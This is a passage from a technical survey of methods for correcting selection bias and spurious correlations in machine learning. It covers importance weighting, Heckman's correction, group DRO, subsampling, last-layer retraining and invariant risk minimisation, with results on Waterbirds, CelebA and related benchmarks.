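Here m is the size of the unlabelled pool, k is the number of distinct kinds of example in the training data, and p₀ is the probability of the rarest kind. B is one divided by the lowest chance of selection, λ is the strength of regularisation, and c depends on the loss function and the kernel. Since p₀ · m is roughly the number of examples of the rarest kind in the pool, quadrupling that number halves the limit. If the lowest chance of selection drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit becomes 100 times as high. The limit is a worst case for regularised kernel methods. It gives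 no guarantee as λ approaches zero, and developers train many neural networks with λ close to zero.

They also tested both estimators on nine public regression datasets, from which they had selected training examples by a known rule. These are four of the results, as mean squared error relative to the variance of the outcome:

| Dataset | No weights | Ideal weights | Clusters | Kernel mean matching |
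|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank queues (bank32nh) | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| Computer activity (cpu-small) | 0.682 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.531 |
| Abalone | 0.654 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 0.709 |
| California housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |

Weights from clusters reduced the average error on all nine datasets, while kernel mean matching increased it on four. For each dataset, Cortes and colleagues tried ten selection rules and reported the one for which ideal weights helped most, so the tests favoured correction in general. Kernel mean matching may have done worse partly because it can't produce weights for held-out examples, which makes its settings hard to tune.

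In all nine tests, selection depended only on the input. If it also depends on the label, weights from unlabelled data can do harm, as the blurry cow photographs illustrate. The two cues, background and shape, indicate the same animal in 74% of the training photographs but in only 50% of the population. To correct for this, a developer would give a weight of 0.68 to photographs in which the cues agree and 1.92 to those in which they disagree. The weighted inputs match the population perfectly, but the background is still right in 69% of the training photographs in which the cues disagree, because the collector preferred photographs whose background matched the animal. After weighting, the background rule scores 83% and the shape rule 64%. Weighting has therefore increased the background rule's lead from 10 percentage points to 19, although in the population that rule is 30 points less accurate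 than the shape rule.

The same procedure works with sharp photographs because the shape cue is always right in them. The cues therefore disagree exactly when a photograph is misaligned, so comparing the two sets of photographs gives weights in the correct ratio of 1 to 9.

### When selection depends on the unseen label

Heckman's correction of 1979 deals with selection that is related to the outcome itself, as in the example of women's wages. It uses two equations:

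wage = β·x + u

a woman takes a job if γ·z + v > 0

where x and z are recorded characteristics, and u and v stand for everything unrecorded. If the same unrecorded things raise both the wage and the chance of working, u and v are correlated, and the women in the sample have a higher u than average. Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. If v has a variance of 1, σ is the standard deviation of u and r is the correlation between u and v, then among women who work

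average u = r · σ · φ(γ·z) / Φ(γ·z)

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is now its cumulative distribution function. The fraction, called the inverse Mills ratio, is about 0.2 for a woman whose characteristics give her a 90% chance of working and about 1.8 for one with a 10% chance. A woman who works despite a 10% chance probably has something unrecorded in her favour, perhaps an unusually good offer.

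The correction has two steps. The first estimates γ from everyone, including the women without jobs, so the researcher needs data on their characteristics too. The second adds each working woman's inverse Mills ratio to the wage regression as another variable, so that the estimate of β no longer includes the effect of selection.

Heckman's correction doesn't contradict Bareinboim and colleagues' result, which rules out recovery only without further assumptions, because Heckman assumed linear equations and normal errors. If z contains nothing beyond x, the correction depends entirely on those assumptions, since the ratio is then just a slightly curved function of variables already in the regression. Researchers therefore look for a variable to include in z that affects whether a woman works but not what she would earn.

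Classifiers need a different correction, since the inverse Mills ratio comes from the linear wage equation. Greene's 2006 method models the label and the selection together, allowing unrecorded influences to affect both, and chooses the parameters that make the observed data most likely. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* that examples without a label contribute nothing to the updates of the classifier's coefficients in this method, so the classifier still learns only from the selected examples.

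Mai and colleagues' algorithm, BiasCorr, uses one model to estimate the chance that an example has a label and another, trained on the labelled examples, to predict the missing labels. It then fits Greene's model to all the examples, using the predicted labels where the real ones are missing and replacing S = 0 with the average estimated chance of selection. The researchers tested it on census records (government or private employment), credit records and a survey of drug use. The table gives accuracy on unselected test data.

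| | Census | Credit | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with all labels | 86.6% | 72.7% | 69.1% |
| Logistic regression with selected labels | 62.4% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Greene's method | 62.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| BiasCorr, labels guessed by logistic regression | 70.1% | 71.6% | 69.2% |
| BiasCorr, labels guessed by a neural network | 85.7% | 71.3% | 67.4% |

These are real gains, but the tests were easier than the problem BiasCorr is meant to solve. Census records kept their labels if the person had more than 12 years of education, and credit records did if the person had been in the same job for over a year. Both characteristics are recorded in the data, so selection did not depend on anything unobserved. If selection depended on the label itself, the model that guesses the missing labels would learn from biased examples and pass its mistakes on. On the census data, most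 of the improvement came from using a neural network instead of logistic regression to guess the missing labels. It is unclear how well that network would have done by itself, because the methods in the comparison were all forms of logistic regression.

### Weights that make the inputs independent

All these methods need some information about people or photographs outside the sample. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to choose weights from the training data alone, for developers who don't know where their model will be used.

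The setting is a linear model of an outcome that isn't quite linear. The stable features determine the outcome apart from noise, but partly through products of features and other nonlinear terms that the model leaves out. If an unstable feature is correlated with those missing terms in the training data, the regression gives it weight as a proxy for them. The proxy fails wherever that correlation is different.

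Decorrelated weighting removes the correlations between inputs, so that no feature can stand in for another. For inputs x₁ to x_p, it looks for weights that make

Σ_j ‖ E_w[x_j · x_rest] − E_w[x_j] · E_w[x_rest] ‖²

as small as possible, where E_w is a weighted average over the training data and x_rest contains all the inputs except x_j. The algorithm alternates between improving the weights and refitting the regression. With unlimited data, one solution is

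w(x) = f(x₁) · f(x₂) · … · f(x_p) / f(x₁, …, x_p)

which is the density that x would have if the inputs were independent, divided by its actual density. The developer doesn't have to know which features are stable.

In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) estimate this ratio by shuffling each column of the data separately, which makes the columns independent, and training a classifier to tell real rows from shuffled ones. Real rows that look shuffled get high weights. They also proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, a tiny error in the model's form can greatly distort its coefficients, even with infinite data. Weighting reduces this distortion but adds random error in proportion to the square root of the average squared weight, which is also used to calculate the effective sample size.

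Kuang and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which biased selection created the correlation. They kept each example with probability |r|^(−5D), where D is the distance between an unstable feature and the noise-free part of the outcome. With r = 1.7, they always kept an example with D = 0 but had only a 7% chance of keeping one with D = 1. Negative values of r produced the opposite correlation. They trained models on data with r = 1.7 and tested them on data with r from −3 to 3, leaving out values between −1 and 1. The table gives the average error over these tests, with the standard deviation across tests in brackets.

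| Training examples | Ordinary regression | Decorrelated weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.509 (0.084) | 0.476 (0.012) |
| 2,000 | 0.514 (0.090) | 0.473 (0.012) |
| 4,000 | 0.526 (0.104) | 0.480 (0.015) |

Ordinary regression did not improve with more selected data, and if anything became slightly worse. Decorrelated weighting was much steadier. Its error was higher than ordinary regression's where the test data had a correlation like the one in training, because it gave up a feature that was useful there, but much lower where the correlation had reversed. With 40 inputs instead of 10, and a slightly weaker selection (r = 1.5), it still had the lower average error, 0.490 compared with 0.532. But it corrected the coefficients of the unstable features much less, reducing their error only from 0.661 to 0.606, compared with a reduction from 0.243 to 0.052 with 10 inputs.

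The same pattern appeared in a test on air pollution in ten American states. Kuang and colleagues trained models on one state's weather records and applied them to all ten. Decorrelated weighting did worse than the alternatives in states with similar weather and better in those where the weather differed most. They chose the settings using data from four of the states, so the test used some information from outside the training state.

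The method depends on two assumptions. First, the inputs must be separable, meaning that every combination of their values has some chance of appearing in the training data. If cows never appear on sand, no weights can make shape and background independent. Second, once the stable features are known, the unstable ones must add no information about the outcome, in both training and deployment. This holds in the artificial data because selection there did not depend on the noise in the outcome. It also holds for sharp photographs of cows, but not for blurry ones. For blurry photographs, decorrelation produces the same weights as a comparison with deployment photographs, 0.68 and 1.92, and increases the background rule's lead in the same way.

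### Why weights can stop working in neural networks

Even correct weights matter only if reducing a model's error on some examples increases it on others. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large neural network can fit every training example, so there is no such tradeoff. If its loss on a misaligned photograph is already almost zero, multiplying that loss by 10 changes very little.

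Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weighting by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer depended clearly on the class weights. Across the 17 weightings, an average of 82% of the models agreed on the label of a test picture. Agreement was slightly lower, at 78%, among networks with the same class weights but different random starting points, although combining nine networks for each weighting raised the first figure.

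A clear picture of a cat is a cat whatever its weight, so weights arguably should not matter in this task. Byrd and Lipton therefore gave 5% of the training pictures the wrong label, which makes the best prediction uncertain and brings the task closer to the first regime. The networks memorised the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

As with duplicated examples, the likely reason is that training approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally analyzed how weights affect both the course of training and the accuracy on new data.

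The effect of reweighting faded slowly. One language model needed over 100 passes through the data before its results under the most extreme weightings stabilised, whereas developers would normally fine-tune it for three or four. Stopping early therefore preserves some of the effect. So does L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights inside the network and so keeps it from approaching the maximum-margin solution. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on regularisation, because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to how the data were selected. Regularisation may also be unreliable. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that L2 regularisation restored some effect in a two-class CIFAR-10 task, but none when the classes were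 unequal in size.

Wang (2021) traces the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* The usual losses shrink exponentially as the margin grows. Multiplying exp(−margin) by 10 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 10, or about 2.3, which hardly matters once margins are large. If the loss shrinks like 1/margin, multiplying it by 10 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, which matters however large the margin is. With these slower-shrinking losses, weights still influenced networks that fitted all the training data, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and the same weights.

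Discarding examples also worked where weighting did not. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the networks' predictions shifted towards the larger class, and weighting the remaining examples to compensate did not shift them back. They suggested removing examples instead of weighting them when the training set is large enough. In the cow and camel example, a developer would have to discard 4,000 of the 4,500 aligned photographs. This would leave 1,000 representative photographs, while the full set would be as informative as 1,800 if the weights worked.

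## Changing the mix of training examples

Removing examples changed the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's networks even where weighting had little lasting effect. Several methods change which examples a model learns from or how much each one counts. Most require someone to record the spurious feature, such as the background, for at least some examples.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers usually compare the methods on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, which was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while in the test set each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits, and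 the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men.

| Waterbirds group | Training pictures | CelebA group | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Women, not blond | 71,629 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Men, not blond | 66,874 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Women, blond | 22,880 |
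| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Men, blond | 1,387 |

After ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' networks had an average accuracy of 97.0% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of only 63.7%; on CelebA, the figures were 94.9% and 47.8%.

### Cutting every group to the same size

The simplest method is to discard pictures at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 56 pictures in each group, or 224 of the original 4,795, and the background no longer predicts the bird.

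Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that networks trained on these small sets had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 85.5% and 79.7% for ordinary training on all the pictures. They concluded that developers who care about the worst group should question the advice to "just collect more data". The networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, which is probably why 224 pictures were enough. Idrissi and colleagues also suspected the tasks might be too easy.

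*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains the improvement theoretically for maximum-margin classifiers, whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples in each group. If the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, a larger group will contain examples that are more extreme, and these push the boundary towards the smaller group. Cutting the groups to equal size removes this asymmetry. The geometric skew also arises because large groups contain rarer cases.

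Idrissi and colleagues also kept all the pictures and sampled from each group equally often. This did almost as well, at 87.6% and 84.3%, but it depended on stopping training early or on strong regularisation. Without these, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points across four datasets, compared with 1.5 points for subsampling.

Subsampling did less well on MultiNLI, where negation words predict the label "contradiction". Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain such a word, so making the groups equal in size discards a lot of data to remove a cue that seldom matters. Worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, barely above the 67.6% from ordinary training.

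### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps all the data but changes the objective. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of L_g, where L_g = (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. In the blurry version of the cow problem, the background rule misclassifies every misaligned photograph, while the shape rule correctly classifies 80% of the photographs in each group. Group DRO would therefore select the shape rule. Unlike importance weighting, it doesn't require selection probabilities, but it requires knowing which photographs are misaligned.

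Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it updates them by

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h)

and then adjusts the network to reduce Σ q_g · L_g. The constant η sets how fast the weights move. For example, suppose that four groups start with weights of 0.25, one has a loss of 1.5 and the others have losses of 0.1. If η is 0.1 and the losses stay the same, the struggling group's weight rises to about 0.57 after ten steps. As its loss falls, the weights stop moving towards it.

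Like importance weighting, group DRO loses most of its effect once a network fits every training example, because all the groups then have a loss near zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried preventing a perfect fit, by penalising large weights far more than usual or by stopping after a single pass through the data.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
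|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the smallest groups. When a network can't fit every training example, minimising the average loss puts most of its errors in the rare groups.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss to account for this, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, and a wider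 search over settings raised it to 91.4%.

The group labels don't have to be exact. In another test on CelebA, the algorithm received a label for lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant labels such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared to 86.7% with the gender labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued that ordinary training often goes wrong only in this layer. To check this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of aligned pictures, then tested them on normal pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

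| Aligned training pictures | Worst group, normal pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks could recognise the birds once the misleading background was gone. They had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned many of the relevant bird features there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without ImageNet pretraining. For these tests they used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. Even when a network's predictions followed the digit, the researchers could usually recover the harder feature from its internal representation. Recovery was poor when the digit matched the label in every training image and the harder picture was a car or truck.

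Their method, deep feature reweighting, starts with ordinary training on all the data. It then discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set in which all groups are the same size. Training the new layer takes minutes because it is just a logistic regression. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

The balanced set came from the validation data, which developers normally use only to choose settings. In Waterbirds, the validation data contains over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, so part of the gain may come from more of these rare pictures. The method also depends on the earlier layers having learned the stable feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and concluded that it can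 help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Finding the misaligned examples without labels

Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, instead used a model's own mistakes to find the examples that need more weight. They first train a network briefly in the ordinary way and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E. They then train a second network to minimise

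λ · Σ_(i in E) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_(i not in E) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where λ is greater than 1. A briefly trained network relies heavily on the background, so its mistakes should include many misaligned pictures. The first round has to be short, because a network that has fitted all the training data makes no mistakes to collect.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the set compared with 1.2% of the training data. But by Liu and colleagues' figures, about half of the error set were waterbirds on water, which are aligned. The first network probably got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are less common than landbirds. Removing them from the set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Training twice therefore corrects for rare labels as well as misleading backgrounds.

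The method still needs some group labels to tune the length of the first round and the value of λ. Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. However, a small number of labels was enough. With 119 labelled validation pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9%.

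Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a small training set without group labels. Their method trains two networks to score the examples:

1. The first network learns the spurious feature. After each pass through the data, example i gets the weight exp(−ℓᵢ / median loss), so examples that are already easy count more in the next pass.
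2. The second network learns what the first one missed. During its training, the method adds the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to the second network's outputs. Examples that the first network already gets right then have a low loss and teach the second network little.
3. Each example gets two scores, its average loss over the training of each network. Average loss serves as a cheap estimate of how much a network has to memorise the example.
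4. The method selects examples with a high first score, which are probably misaligned. It fills any remaining places with other examples, spread evenly from low to high second scores.

A new network then trains on the selected examples in nearly the ordinary way, with weights to balance the labels. Using the selected 10% of Waterbirds, it had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the same training on all the data and 62.2% on a random 10%. A random 10% balanced using group labels gave 92.7%, so the method did almost as well as having the group labels.

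The 10% figure happens to suit Waterbirds because it amounts to about 480 pictures, enough for all 240 misaligned ones and as many aligned ones. A much larger selection would have to consist mostly of aligned pictures. On coloured digits, where 99.5% of examples were aligned, the method scored 83.4% and the selection balanced with group labels scored 71.7%, though the second score varied widely between runs.

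### How the methods compare

Idrissi and colleagues tested several of these methods, using the same hyperparameter search for each. The next table compares the worst-group accuracies they measured with those that Sagawa, Liu, Kirichenko, Fazla and their colleagues reported.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, Idrissi | Waterbirds, others | CelebA, Idrissi | CelebA, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
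| Ordinary training | Validation data, for tuning | 85.5% | 63.7–74.9% | 79.7% | 46.9–47.8% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | Training and validation data | 89.1% | | 85.6% | |
| Sampling groups equally often | Training and validation data | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 87.1% | 91.4% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data, for tuning and retraining | | 92.9% | | 88.3% |
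| Training twice | Validation data, for tuning | 85.6% | 86.7% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Memorisation-guided selection | None | | 91.9% | | |

On CelebA, the results for ordinary training differ by more than 30 points between papers, far more than any two remedies in the table differ from each other. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. This wide search is the most likely reason for their higher figure. In their tests, training twice had no advantage over ordinary training on either dataset. Differences of one or two points between the other remedies mean little, because results varied by that much between runs.

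Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter most for choosing settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A method that trains without group labels may therefore still perform poorly on the worst group if the developer has no group labels for choosing its settings.

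### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods and found that benchmarks often rank methods differently. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

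They proposed three tests of a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To define "similar", they measured how much the spurious feature adds to a task's difficulty:

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model) ]

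K is high if giving the groups equal weight in training makes the model much better at predicting the labels of the worst group.

Waterbirds (K = 1.32) and CelebA (K = 2.39) passed all three tests. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three because ordinary training did about equally well on all its groups. MultiNLI failed the third test. NICO++ had a K of −0.47, which suggests that its difficulty comes mainly from something other than the labelled spurious feature, so there is little reason to expect a method built to remove such features to do well on it.

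The third test is less independent than it looks, because K measures how much reweighting helps. Benchmarks with a high K are by definition those on which one family of remedies works, so it's unsurprising that they rank those remedies alike. Passing the tests also doesn't make Waterbirds a good model of hospital data, since its images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds and hospital images aren't made that way.

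Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their trial, choosing this way gave the best result or tied for it on five of eight datasets, but the gains were mostly small. They also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark because its two gender categories, assigned by outside annotators, reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

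### Making examples that break the correlation

If misaligned examples are rare, a developer can make some. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment. An editor might change "a gripping horror film" to "a dull horror film". The word "horror" then appears once with each label, so within the pair it doesn't help predict the label. Classifiers trained on the originals and the edits together depended less on mentions of genre than classifiers trained on either set alone. Researchers call such pairs counterfactually augmented data.

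Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained why training on such data has had mixed results on new distributions. Editing an example to change its label breaks the label's link to the words that stay the same but strengthens its link to the words that change. If editors keep making the same few changes, the model learns those and may ignore other features that are just as reliable.

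Editing can also strengthen an existing spurious correlation. Suppose that a dataset has 500 sentence pairs labelled "entailment" and 500 labelled "contradiction", and that a negation word appears in 50 of the entailments and 150 of the contradictions. The odds ratio between negation and contradiction is about 4. Editors then turn each entailment into a contradiction, and 400 of the 500 new sentences contain a negation word because adding "not" is the easiest edit. In the combined data, 550 of 1,000 contradictions contain negation, compared with 50 of 500 entailments, and the odds ratio rises to 11. Joshi and He propose collecting more varied edits, which requires instructing the editors differently.

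Generative models can now edit training images. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses one program to find the bird in a picture and another to trace its outline. An image generator then repaints everything else to match a prompt such as "lake" or "forest", making four new versions of each training picture. A network first learns to give versions of the same bird similar internal representations and other birds different ones. It then trains with group DRO.

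The full method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 0.2 points above last-layer retraining. Without the step that matches versions of the same bird, it reached 89.6%, which is lower than the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO without generated pictures, so the new pictures alone did not help on this dataset. The full method had a larger lead on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, with 81.7% compared with 78.3% for the best alternative.

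Repainting works only if the developer knows that the background is the problem and can separate it from the object. It would not have helped with Zech and colleagues' X-rays, because a model could identify the hospital from most regions of the image, including those showing the patient. The new examples must also include some that fit the original correlation and some that break it. Otherwise the model may learn the reverse correlation, as may have happened with the fine-tuning on SpuriVerse.

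### Removing one spurious feature can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one spurious feature, but real photographs may have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious features. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training set, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a city car, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

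The table gives each method's accuracy when the groups appear in the same proportions as in training, and its accuracy on the groups where one or both cues mislead.

| Training method | Training proportions | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Subsampling by background only | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling by object only | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
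| Subsampling by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Balancing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by 30 points on images where the object was misleading. The object still matches the car 95% of the time in the balanced set, so it becomes the easiest cue available. This is a serious objection to any remedy that targets a single known feature. But balancing also doubled accuracy on images where both the background and the object were misleading, the group on which ordinary training had been least accurate.

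Training twice had the same problem, because the first network learned the background before the object. After one pass through the data, its mistakes were mostly on images with misleading backgrounds, and after two passes, mostly on images with misleading objects. The second network then relied less on the cue behind those mistakes and more on the other.

One option is to label both features. Balancing all eight groups removes both correlations, but it leaves only 1% of the data, and accuracy falls on everything except pictures where both cues are misleading. Group DRO with both sets of labels kept all the data and reached 75.2% accuracy on those pictures. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble does not need these feature labels for individual pictures. It makes altered copies of the training pictures, some with swapped backgrounds and others with swapped objects, and trains a separate last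 layer on each kind. Another classifier estimates which kind a new picture resembles and combines the predictions accordingly.

This still requires a list of the spurious features, and the list may be incomplete. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently because the pictures came from carton manufacturers. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. ImageNet had been in use for over a decade by then, and balancing its backgrounds and textures would not have removed the correlation between the watermark and cartons.

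### Can a dataset be fully balanced?

A more ambitious proposal for text is to balance the training examples so that no single word predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this would not be enough and that balancing further would do harm.

Balancing single words leaves combinations of words unbalanced. "Good" and "not" can each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews while "not good" appears only in negative ones. "Not good" predicts a negative label because of what it means, but other combinations will predict a label only because of how the reviews were collected, and more capable models can use weaker and more complicated correlations of this kind. A developer could balance pairs of words next, then triples. But if every combination up to whole reviews were balanced, each review would appear equally often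 with both labels, and a model could not learn to predict the label from the text.

They also argue that many correlations are useful knowledge. If a story says that someone crossed the Atlantic in seven hours, a reader assumes that they flew. To remove this association, a dataset would need just as many stories in which someone made the seven-hour crossing by ship. A model trained on it would lack a piece of common sense that people use to understand what a text leaves out. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models more context, letting them decline to answer or ask for clarification, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

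The argument against balancing everything is strong, but the methods tested on Waterbirds balance only one feature, which someone has judged unreliable. Equalising the four groups leaves the bird's shape as informative as before. The judgement can be wrong, or right for one use and wrong for another, because habitat is real evidence about what kind of bird is in a picture. When Kirichenko and colleagues weighted the test groups by their training proportions, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. A developer who has good reason to expect those proportions in deployment, and who doesn't mind errors falling mainly on the rare groups, would do better to leave the data unbalanced.

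## Learning relations that hold across environments

Balancing a dataset removes only the spurious features that someone has identified, so it can miss ones like the watermark in ImageNet's carton images. Another family of methods doesn't require a list of such features, only a record of where each example came from, such as a hospital or a country. If the relation between a feature and the label varies between sources, it may vary again in deployment, so these methods train a model to rely on relations that are the same in every source.

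### Mechanisms that stay fixed

The idea comes from research on causes and effects. A mechanism, the process by which a variable gets its value from its causes, usually goes on working in the same way when something else changes. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + further noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Suppose a developer wants to predict Y and has data from two environments, with σ² = 10 in the first and σ² = 20 in the second. If the developer uses only X₁, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments, and it describes the mechanism by which X₁ causes Y. With both variables, the best coefficients for X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The two-variable model is more accurate in both environments because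 X₂ is almost a copy of Y. But where σ² is only 0.1, the two-variable model fitted in the second environment would have about nine times the squared error of the model that uses X₁ alone.

Selection produces a similar pattern if collectors in different places choose differently. In the earlier example, 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. A developer can see that the background predicts the label more reliably in one country than in the other without knowing either collector's selection probabilities.

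The share of each label has to stay the same too. If half of the animals are cows, a blurry shape that is right 80% of the time means an 80% chance of a cow. If only a fifth are cows, the same shape means a 50% chance. A method that looks for constant relations might then reject the stable feature. Grunenwald and colleagues describe this problem for tasks in which the label causes the features, and they kept the labels balanced in their experiments to avoid it.

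In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) points out that every method needs some assumption about the task. Methods that learn relations that hold across environments assume that the differences between the training environments reveal which relations will fail later.

### Three penalties for unstable relations

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w that uses those features. The aim is to

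minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment e

Here R_e is the expected loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. If Φ includes the background, the best weight for it differs between the two countries, so no single w is best in both.

Checking this condition exactly would mean training a new classifier for every candidate Φ. In the practical version, Φ produces the prediction directly, and w is a single number that multiplies it and stays at 1:

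minimise Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

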